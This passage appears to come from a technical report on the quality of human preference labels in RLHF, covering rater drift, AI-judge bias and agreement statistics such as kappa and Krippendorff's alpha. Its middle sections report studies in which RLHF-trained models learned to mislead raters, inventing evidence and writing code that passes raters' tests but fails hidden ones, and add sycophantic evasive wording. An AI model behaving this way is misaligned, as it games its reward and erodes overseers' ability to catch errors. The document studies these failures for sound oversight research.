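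On matters of taste, exposure can have the opposite effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with a warmer or colder version of one model every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more, while the difference in perceived helpfulness didn't change significantly. Raters who see a style all day might therefore come to value it less than ordinary users do, which would also move their labels away from the intended judgment.

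*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI and human excerpts in the style of the same authors. When the AI had only been prompted, readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human prose, while other college-educated readers preferred the AI's. This result compares different groups at one time, so it doesn't show that exposure to AI writing changed anyone's taste.

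The result of the mixing calculation depends on the direction of any change in people's taste. Suppose people move a tenth of the way towards the model's taste after each round, with s = 0.3 and b = 0.5. The model and the people then both keep moving in the judge's direction, eventually by about 0.02 per round, while the gap between them settles at 0.18, slightly smaller than the 0.21 found with fixed human taste. A developer who compared the model only with its current raters would see a small, stable error and miss the movement. If people instead tire of the model's style, their labels push against the judge's bias. None of these experiments followed preference raters over months of work, so the actual direction is unknown.

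### The case for openly used AI feedback

AI judges are cheap and fast and can label far more pairs than any pool of raters. Yeh and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which feedback from weak language models, trained for the task, matched or exceeded fully human-labeled data. They also warn that AI feedback can be biased or inconsistent and can miss human values. For questions with checkable answers, a strong model may well be a better judge than a hurried rater. A developer can reasonably train on such labels. A dataset that records which model produced each label isn't contaminated, even if some labels are wrong.

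An AI judge's bias shifts the reward model by the same amount whether its use is disclosed or hidden, provided it supplies the same share of the labels. But when its use is disclosed, the developer can measure that shift by comparing AI and human labels on the same pairs, and can choose a judge unrelated to the policy. If someone mixes AI and human labels without recording which are which, the developer can't do either reliably, and the held-out labels will also be an unrecorded mix.

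In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models and checked whether the labels led to the right statistical conclusions. With just 100 human labels, researchers would have found an effect that didn't exist about 10% of the time. Combining human and AI labels without correction raised that to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections brought false findings down to the intended rate, but made researchers miss real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points.

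These were hypothesis tests, and a reward model may still work despite errors that would ruin a regression. The corrections also need labels known to be human. If some of those labels were secretly copied from the AI, the corrected estimate will still be biased towards the AI's answers, and its margin of error won't show the bias.

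## When the model's answers change and the raters do not

Labels can get worse even when people make all of them and work as carefully as they did last year, because the raters now judge different answers. Developers can't avoid this by reusing old answers. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on the newest policy's answers. Meta therefore collected new pairs of answers from its latest models before each new round of training.

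As training proceeds, the two answers in a pair may become closer in quality, longer, more specialised, or more likely to look right. These changes often happen together, but some do far more harm than others.

### From close answers to convincing ones

Suppose the policy has stopped recommending boiling, and both its answers to the lead question are now correct and clear. Careful raters who used to split 80 to 20 now split 60 to 40. Two of them judging independently give the same label 52% of the time, down from 68%. The labels haven't degraded, because the intended judgment has itself moved towards a coin toss. They do carry less information, and a developer needs about 13 times as many of them to be equally sure which answer most raters prefer. But a mistake costs little when both answers are good. (Close answers aren't always good ones. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often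 only better than the alternative, and that both can be wrong.)

Longer and more specialised answers are a bigger problem because raters may be unable to tell which answer is better, even when one clearly is. A chemist with an hour could find the error in a two-page answer about pipe corrosion, but a generalist with 15 minutes may guess, which adds random error, or judge by the headings, which adds shared bias. Giving raters more time or using better-qualified raters would restore much of the lost accuracy.

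Answers that look right but are wrong do the most damage. Raters confidently agree on the wrong answer, and training against the reward model then pushes the policy towards more answers like it, which weakens human oversight.

### Fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2

The *Llama 2* paper has an unusually detailed public record of how preference pairs change during training. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The table shows four of the 14 weekly batches. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

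| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per answer | Average tokens per conversation, with one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 163 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 | 1,008 |

Over the same period, raters marked a much larger share of pairs "negligibly better/unsure" and a smaller share "significantly better". Meta attributes this to better models writing the later answers, so that raters increasingly had to choose between two equally good ones.

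That is plausible, but other things changed too. Meta asked raters to start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones, deliberately collected more long conversations, and kept adding raters. A rater pool that had started to avoid the strongest category would also produce this pattern. To tell these explanations apart, Meta would have needed later raters to judge some of the early pairs.

The paper's figures also show how far reward-model accuracy can fall just because the answers get closer in quality. On Meta's helpfulness data, the helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the "significantly better" choices, 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better/unsure". If these categories first made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the data, and later 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, overall accuracy would drop from 70.2% to 61.7%, although neither the raters nor the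 reward model had got worse at any kind of pair.

Some researchers discard weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people often reversed their "slightly better" choices three days later, and it tests models only on pairs with a "much better" answer. This gives a cleaner test, but applying the same filter routinely during training would remove a growing share of each batch while keeping every pair in which a wrong answer had thoroughly convinced the rater.

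### Wrong answers that more people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people get worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained with RLHF. The study used two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, 35 freelancers hired through Upwork saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two options, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests.

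The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One learned from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

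People then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They earned more money for correct judgments.

| Result, before and after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
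| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, people were wrong more than half the time.

The raters were as careful with the later model as with the earlier one. Readers used the full three minutes for both, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Even so, between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the later model.

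The earlier reading model sometimes argued for one option and then picked the other, which exposed the mistake. The later model stayed consistent and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The later programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that the students looked for first. In one example, the later program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the student's first test.

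Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers can be fooled in the same way. They also tested a detector that uses the model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of this result. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the policy saw only about the first 482 tokens of each passage during training. That was usually too little to answer the question, so the policy often had to guess. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether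 it was true.

A rerun of the version with the general reward gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with a newer model, and had the policy reason before answering. The reward and the true accuracy then rose together, and accuracy passed 70%. When the passages were withheld again but the other changes were kept, accuracy fell back to near chance. But it no longer declined as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original pattern.

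Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper called its setup a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't mention that the reward model was never given the passage. Readers therefore had good reason to think the result was more general than it was.

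The criticism concerns how the model came to write convincing wrong answers, not the measurements of the raters, who did accept more wrong answers from the later model while working just as hard. The study is therefore still good evidence that a change in the answers alone can badly reduce raters' accuracy, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF causes such a change. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found milder flaws in the programming task, where training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and said they would be somewhat surprised if those flaws explained most of the effect.

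They also accept the general risk, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already caused this problem in deployed systems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides similar evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures show that satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but they don't measure whether evaluators got worse at spotting errors.

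### Separating the raters from the material

A developer can find out whether the raters or the answers have changed by giving current raters some old pairs. Suppose raters agreed with one another on 75% of pairs in round 1 but only 66% in round 5. The developer mixes some unmarked round-1 pairs into the current work.

| | Round-1 pairs | Round-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Round-1 raters | 75% | Not measured |
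| Round-5 raters | 74% | 66% |

The nine-point fall then splits into two parts:

$$75 - 66 = \underbrace{(75 - 74)}_{\text{raters}} + \underbrace{(74 - 66)}_{\text{material}} = 1 + 8$$

About one point of the drop comes from the raters and eight from the material. If the current raters had reached only 68% on the old pairs, the raters would account for seven points and the material for two. Each percentage is based on 1,000 pairs, so each difference has a standard error of about two points. Chance could easily explain the one-point change in raters, but not the eight-point effect of the material.

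The empty cell in the table matters because a change in raters can do more harm on new pairs than on old ones. Suppose raters have stopped reading the last paragraph. They still reach 74% agreement on short round-1 answers, but on long round-5 answers they miss the decisive error, and the calculation wrongly attributes the resulting drop to the material. To test for this, the developer can give rested raters extra time on a sample of round-5 pairs. If agreement rises from 66% to 70%, about four of the eight lost points depend on working conditions and can be recovered.

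The remaining gap could come from harmless near-ties or from answers that raters can't judge. Experts working without a time limit can help tell the two cases apart.

| Ordinary raters | Experts with enough time | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | The answers are close, or it is a matter of taste |
| Split | Agree on one answer | The pair is too long or specialised for the raters |
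| Agree on one answer | Agree on the other | The answer misleads raters, or raters share a bias |

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Without the experts, a developer would not see the last row of that table. Suppose the policy starts recommending boiling again, now with an invented quotation from a health agency, and nearly every rater believes it, so agreement on that pair is close to 100%. If a fifth of the round-5 pairs are like this, with 95% agreement, and the rest average about 59%, overall agreement is still 66%. The comparison with old pairs still gives one point for raters and eight for material, because the old pairs contain no answers like this.

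Agreement between raters can even rise as their accuracy falls. In Wen's reading task with the general reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% before RLHF to 70.2% afterwards. If every wrong answer fooled the same share of people, two independent raters would have agreed on 50% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 58% afterwards.

Disagreement among raters is also a limited measure of difficulty, because an answer that fools all of them would count as easy. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. An AI judge matched the human verdict better when the people agreed. The paper takes this as evidence that disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty, which is probably true for near-ties.

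A developer therefore needs a check on correctness that doesn't depend on the raters' impressions. Wen and colleagues tested programs with an average of 34 tests per problem, while the reward used only two. They checked reading answers against ones that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. A developer could do the same for a sample of each round's factual and coding prompts, and track how often raters accept a wrong answer. With 200 wrong answers per round, that rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a rise from 47% to 70% would be obvious.

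### Tools that split or criticise long answers

Some researchers try to make long answers easier to judge. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that uses GPT-4 to split both answers into short claims. It greys out the less relevant claims and draws lines between similar ones. The rater can still read the full text.

In one test, 160 people each judged five pairs with DxHF and five on an ordinary screen. Their accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it, and each judgment took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Among people who were not completely certain of their choices, the gain in accuracy was 6.4 points. In another test, with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full tool, 65.7% without the lines and 63% without the greying, but these differences are too small to mean much with so few people.

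The experiment used only ten pairs, and the researchers had removed anything that needed specialist knowledge. "Accuracy" meant matching the preference labels in Anthropic's public dataset. If the original raters had preferred a convincing falsehood, a DxHF user who also chose it would count as correct. The tool also doesn't check claims, so a rater who doesn't know any chemistry is no better off when it displays "Boiling removes lead" as a short, readable line. Shi, Cheng and colleagues add that the tool doesn't suit judgments of tone or coherence, and that the model that splits the text could introduce its own bias.

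Showing raters evidence for each claim addresses part of this. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an AI system split sentences from Gemini's answers into claims and searched the web for evidence. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3%. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and versions that also showed the AI's judgment became harmful. A developer would have to keep testing such a tool after introducing it.

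The same paper describes the results for critiques as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Debates between AI systems helped human judges only when the debaters knew something the judges didn't.

The largest recent test gives more reason for caution. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about topics such as facts, deception and unsafe plans, choosing tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes. In one version, Gemini broke each task into smaller questions, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater. The majority answer of three raters was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it.

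Despite that small overall gain, raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions it got right. In one set of factual questions, the tool had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters mostly reviewed the model's work. They also became worse at recognising detailed plans for unsafe actions, with accuracy falling from 89.7% to 84.9%. The comparison is observational, so the tool may not have caused all of the difference. Even so, a developer should test any such tool separately on questions that the AI gets wrong, because average accuracy can improve while raters catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

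## Measuring agreement among raters over time

The cheapest way to monitor raters is to have two people judge some of the same response pairs and count how often their choices match. This doesn't require correct answers, which most preference pairs don't have. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) points out that two careful people can legitimately prefer different answers. However, agreement can change for several reasons, and some serious failures leave it unchanged or raise it.

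### Raw agreement, kappa, alpha and Gwet's coefficient

Raw agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand and suits a fixed task with fixed options, but it doesn't correct for chance. On two-way choices, a rater who flips a coin will match any other rater half the time on average, so 73% agreement is only 23 percentage points above chance.

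Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>, from how often each rater uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_q a_q b_q$$

Here a<sub>q</sub> and b<sub>q</sub> are the shares of the first and second rater's labels that fall in category q. If both raters choose the left-hand answer half the time, p<sub>e</sub> is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.23/0.50 = 0.46. Kappa is 1 when two raters always match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance.

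Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who judge the same items, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. On a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

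$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, for example as 0 or 1 for unordered categories and as a distance for ratings. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) used alpha for five experts because it handles several raters, ordered scales and missing ratings. Alpha therefore suits most preference projects, where each rater sees only a fraction of the pairs. For unordered categories, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes alpha and Fleiss' kappa as the most flexible measures in the number of raters and categories they allow.

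Gwet's AC1 keeps the formula for kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_q \pi_q(1-\pi_q)$$

Q is the number of categories and π<sub>q</sub> is the average share of labels in category q. This estimate never exceeds 1/Q and shrinks when nearly all labels fall in one category, the case the coefficient is meant for. A version called AC2 handles ordered ratings.

### How skewed labels lower kappa

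Suppose two raters work separately and each picks the better answer 84% of the time. They agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of pairs. If the software randomizes which answer appears on the left, each rater picks "left" about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.46.

Suppose the developer records the same choices as "new model" or "old model", and the new model wrote the better answer in 90% of the pairs. Each rater chooses the new model 77% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.65 and kappa drops to 0.24.

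| How the developer records the choices | Raw agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 73% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| New or old model | 73% | 0.24 | 0.59 |

The raters' choices are identical in both rows. Kappa fell because the labels became lopsided, and AC1 rose for the same reason.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree often, which medical researchers call the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calculates that the paradox becomes evident once one category holds more than about 60% of cases, and finds AC1 more stable. In the table, AC1 also changes less than kappa, though it still changes. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test questions. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet kappa was exactly 0, because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%.

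Switching coefficients partway through a project can look like a change in quality. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, agreement between one pair of clinicians on the same diagnoses was 0.565 by kappa and 0.757 by AC1. On a popular scale for kappa, the first figure is "moderate" and the second "substantial", but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that this scale doesn't apply to AC1.

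When raters choose between two options shown in shuffled order, with no ties, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to a chart of raw agreement. For other labels, a developer should plot raw agreement and the share of each label alongside kappa.

### Agreement in published RLHF projects

Three early projects published raw agreement. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared summaries of Reddit posts. The InstructGPT figures come from Ouyang and colleagues, and Anthropic's from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The last column converts each figure to kappa, assuming balanced two-way choices.

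| Project | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Raters with one another | 72% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI summaries, one subset | Raters with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| OpenAI summaries, same subset | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Raters who labeled training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Separate raters, hired without a screening test | 77.3% | 0.55 |
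| Anthropic's assistant | Raters with researchers | about 63% | 0.26 |

InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed with one another more than its screened raters did. Unless the two groups judged different kinds of response pairs, better rater selection doesn't explain the higher agreement.

Anthropic chose its raters by the quality of their writing rather than by agreement, and about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the early data. The 63% agreement figure comes from about 320 comparisons. Anthropic suspected these were unrepresentative because its preference model also did worse on them. It changed the rater pool during the project and thought quality had probably improved, but a single figure can't show a trend.

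In Meta's final evaluations of Llama 2, three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale. Meta reported AC2 values between 0.37 and 0.55, with the lowest values when the two models had similar win rates. These AC2 values aren't comparable with the kappas in the table.

Recent figures vary even more. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of generated images. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) also used three raters and 400 pairs, from dialogues about dementia care. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had 33 students compare chatbot answers from Anthropic's public dataset.

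| Material | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Images | 83.8% when both raters chose a side; Fleiss' kappa 0.49 with ties as a third label |
| Dementia-care dialogues | Fleiss' kappa 0.52; alpha 0.59 |
| Persuasive arguments | 56.0%; alpha 0.12 |
| Chatbot answers | 59%, or 81% if "no preference" counts as matching anything; weighted kappa 0.40 |

Much of this range comes from differences in the material, but how ties are counted also matters a great deal. The students' agreement on the same choices was 59% or 81%, depending on the rule for ties. Changing that rule halfway through a project can create or hide a 20-point drop.

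Filtering can have an even larger effect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 pairs. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most, then dropped any pair on which those three differed by more than two points. They also credit strict recruitment for the high figure, but filtering alone raised Dsouza and Kovatchev's weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 when they dropped the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which kept the labels that others would have removed, found only 0.27 and 0.39 in two other datasets.

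Filtering out labels with low agreement may well leave better labels for training. But if raters get worse, the filter removes more labels and the agreement coefficient for the remaining ones stays high. To notice the decline, a developer has to calculate agreement before filtering and track how much the filter removes.

### Seven batches of Setswana tweets

The projects above mostly published one agreement figure for a whole dataset, but Abdulmumin and colleagues published one for every batch. Three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then worked through seven main batches of 500. The software recorded the time of every label.

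The researchers used Randolph's free-marginal kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. With five categories, chance agreement is 0.20, so readers can calculate the raw agreement between pairs of students from kappa.

| Batch | Kappa | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 71% |
| 7 | 0.60 | 68% |
| All | 0.76 | 81% |

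The cumulative figure of 0.76 still counts as "excellent" by the usual convention for this coefficient, although the last batch is far lower. The coefficient is also inflated here because three of the five categories account for over 97% of the tweets. A kappa based on the labels' actual shares would be about 0.7 overall, and about 0.5 in the last batch if its mix of labels was typical.

Faster work doesn't explain the drop. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during practice to under 9 seconds by batch 6, but most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply after the pace had levelled off. The students also took about as long on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where they split. Someone monitoring only speed would therefore have become concerned in batch 2 and missed the drop in batch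 5.

Harder tweets are also an unlikely cause. Agreement was almost the same for short and long tweets, and whether or not a language detector ranked Setswana as the most likely language. Both are crude measures of difficulty, though. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, which are hard to tell apart when people comment on politics indirectly or ironically.

The students' average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in practice to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and two of the three students produced more runs of five or longer. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as inattentive labeling. But a batch dominated by one label also produces longer runs. If 60% of tweets are neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, an attentive rater seeing them in random order will average runs of 1.85. All three students saw the same tweets, however, and one student's runs grew less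 consistently than the others'. So the tweets alone probably don't explain the change, and the other two students had either become less attentive or begun to favour one label.

### Were the students working independently?

The strongest pattern concerned timing. For each tweet, Abdulmumin and colleagues measured the time between the first and last student's label.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
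|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that students who labeled a tweet at the same time had similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. Later batches were spread over more days, partly because of university deadlines, and the students' standards could have diverged.

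The table fits this explanation badly. Standards that shift over time should reduce agreement gradually. Instead, kappa drops by 0.18 once the gap passes one minute, then stays level for gaps of up to a day.

The number of tweets in each row is also surprising. Suppose the students started together and worked at the same average speed, and each one's time per tweet varied by about 10 seconds. After 100 tweets, two of them would typically be about two minutes apart. Many tweets should then fall in the second row, but it contains only 120, compared with 901 in the first. The students probably kept pace with each other on purpose, perhaps in the same room or on a call.

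If so, they may have talked about the tweets or copied one another. According to the paper, the students worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels, but the software couldn't have stopped them from talking. Discussion can raise agreement by this much. In OpenAI's summarisation project, researchers agreed on 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) advises caution about the 95% figure. None of this proves that the students conferred, since they could have sat together and still judged separately.

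The answer affects how to interpret the decline. With a free-marginal kappa, a batch's score is the weighted average of its parts' scores. If the students labeled 80% of an early batch together, scoring 0.98, and the rest separately, scoring 0.65, the batch would score 0.91. A later batch with no tweets labeled together would score 0.65. Those numbers are close to the actual scores at the start and end of the project, so the students might have stopped working together without getting worse at labeling. The published time groups aren't divided by batch, which leaves both explanations open. The researchers released the timestamps, so others can check. A more direct test would be to have each student relabel some of the 901 tweets alone.

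Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, and label together in live online sessions where possible. The short window sensibly keeps the raters' circumstances similar. Live sessions would probably raise kappa, but if the raters influence one another, the higher value no longer measures how reliably each one judges. The study gives much better support to its advice to report kappa for every batch.

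### Setting up a monitor

Measuring agreement requires some pairs that more than one rater judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* collected one label for most comparisons but took 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. The developer should choose the shared pairs at random and leave them unmarked, because raters may take extra care with pairs they know are shared. Vendors typically deliver preference data in weekly batches, as Lambert describes, so a week is a natural window. The developer should calculate agreement separately for each window, because a cumulative figure can hide a collapse, as it did for the Setswana tweets.

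How many shared pairs a window needs depends on how small a change matters. Liu and colleagues model a rater who judges carefully some of the time and otherwise flips a coin. For balanced choices, their model implies

$$\kappa = \eta^2(2p-1)^2$$

where η is the share of pairs that each rater judges carefully, and p is the probability that a careful rater picks the more popular answer. With η = 1 and p = 0.84, kappa is 0.46 and raw agreement 73%. If one label in ten becomes a coin flip, kappa falls to 0.37 and raw agreement to 69%.

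That four-point drop is hard to detect because, with 400 shared pairs, the 95% interval around 73% is about 4.4 points either way, or 0.09 in kappa. A developer needs about 2,000 shared pairs in each of two windows to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop between them. Longer windows supply more pairs but delay detection. Change-point methods handle this trade-off more formally.

Published checks are often much smaller. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement on a 5% sample of 1,331 pairs of legal answers, or about 67 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts who rated one aspect of emotional support had a kappa of 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Such a sample could detect only a very large drop in agreement. Intervals should be wider still when a few raters supply most of the labels,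 because one person rating poorly for a week then affects many pairs.

Measuring agreement separately for each pair of raters can help identify whose ratings have changed. If rater C starts choosing at random on 40% of response pairs while A and B rate as before, C's agreement with both A and B should fall, while A and B should agree with each other about as often as before.

| Rater pair | Before | After |
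|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 73% |
| A and C | 73% | 64% |
| B and C | 73% | 64% |
| Average | 73% | 67% |

Average agreement alone doesn't show whether one rater has slipped or everyone has slipped a little. In the image study, the three pairs of raters agreed 84.9%, 81.9% and 84.6% of the time, so nobody stood out. Comparing raters in a large pool takes planning, because any two of them may have few samples in common. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used about 1,000 raters, who rarely judged the same samples. A developer with that many raters can compare each one with everybody else who judged the same samples.

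The monitor should also measure agreement separately for each type of item, because a growing share of hard pairs lowers agreement even if the raters haven't changed. Sorting items by topic, length and model version catches some of these shifts, but not those where pairs of the same type get harder. Harder pairs lower agreement in the formula just as carelessness does. Lowering p from 0.84 to 0.81, for example, also brings raw agreement down to 69%.

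All these breakdowns require individual labels, each recorded with the rater's identity and the time. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare groups of raters in four public datasets but could do so in only two. In the third, no two people had rated the same item, and the fourth contained only combined scores.

### When agreement points the wrong way

Even a well-designed monitor can mislead. The table gives three invented cases, using the lead question and the condolence letters.

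| Change | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| All raters come to favour the advice to boil | 68% | 68% |
| Raters take 60% of their choices on the letters from one chatbot | 52% | 71% |
| People with different tastes join a uniform pool | 82% | 55% |

In the first case, the share of raters who choose the correct answer, p, falls from 80% to 20%. Two raters agree with probability p² + (1−p)², which is 68% at both values. If the pool drifts slowly, agreement dips to 50% and then recovers, and a developer might think the problem has been solved. If a team leader's new rule reverses every rater's choice overnight, agreement stays at 68%.

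In the second case, careful people split 60 to 40 over each pair of letters, and the chatbot picks the more popular letter in three pairs out of four. Agreement rises because raters who copy the same source match each other every time. Copying can also make a rater look more skilled. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels for texts from 14 research papers. AI models agreed with the human coders more than crowd workers did, both on average (alpha of 0.33 against 0.20) and in 11 of the 14 papers. A vendor that rewards agreement with trusted coders would therefore favour a crowd worker who secretly submits a model's answers. A later test removes the part of raters' agreement that an AI's answer explains.

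Very high agreement can be a sign that raters aren't judging independently. Independent raters can't, on average, agree with one another more often than they would agree with themselves when judging afresh. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices after three days. If such raters agreed with one another 85% of the time on the same pairs, they would probably be relying on the same source or shortcut.

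In the third case, everyone in the original pool prefers the plainer letter with probability 0.90. The developer adds an equal number of raters who prefer it with probability 0.40. Agreement falls by 27 percentage points, but nobody has become careless, and the labels may now represent users better. Adding a "no preference" button or telling raters to trust their own taste can have a similar effect.

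### What disagreement can reveal

Disagreements in real data are often honest in this way. Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting disagreements that involved only slight preferences or ties. They then read 100 conflicting pairs from each dataset and classified the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, were a cause in 14% and 24%.

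A developer can use these causes to decide what to fix. If raters disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, the prompt needs to be clearer. Disagreements over length may reflect a difference of taste worth preserving, but a growing share caused by missed errors points to degradation. The total agreement rate doesn't distinguish these causes, so someone has to read a sample of the disagreements from each window.

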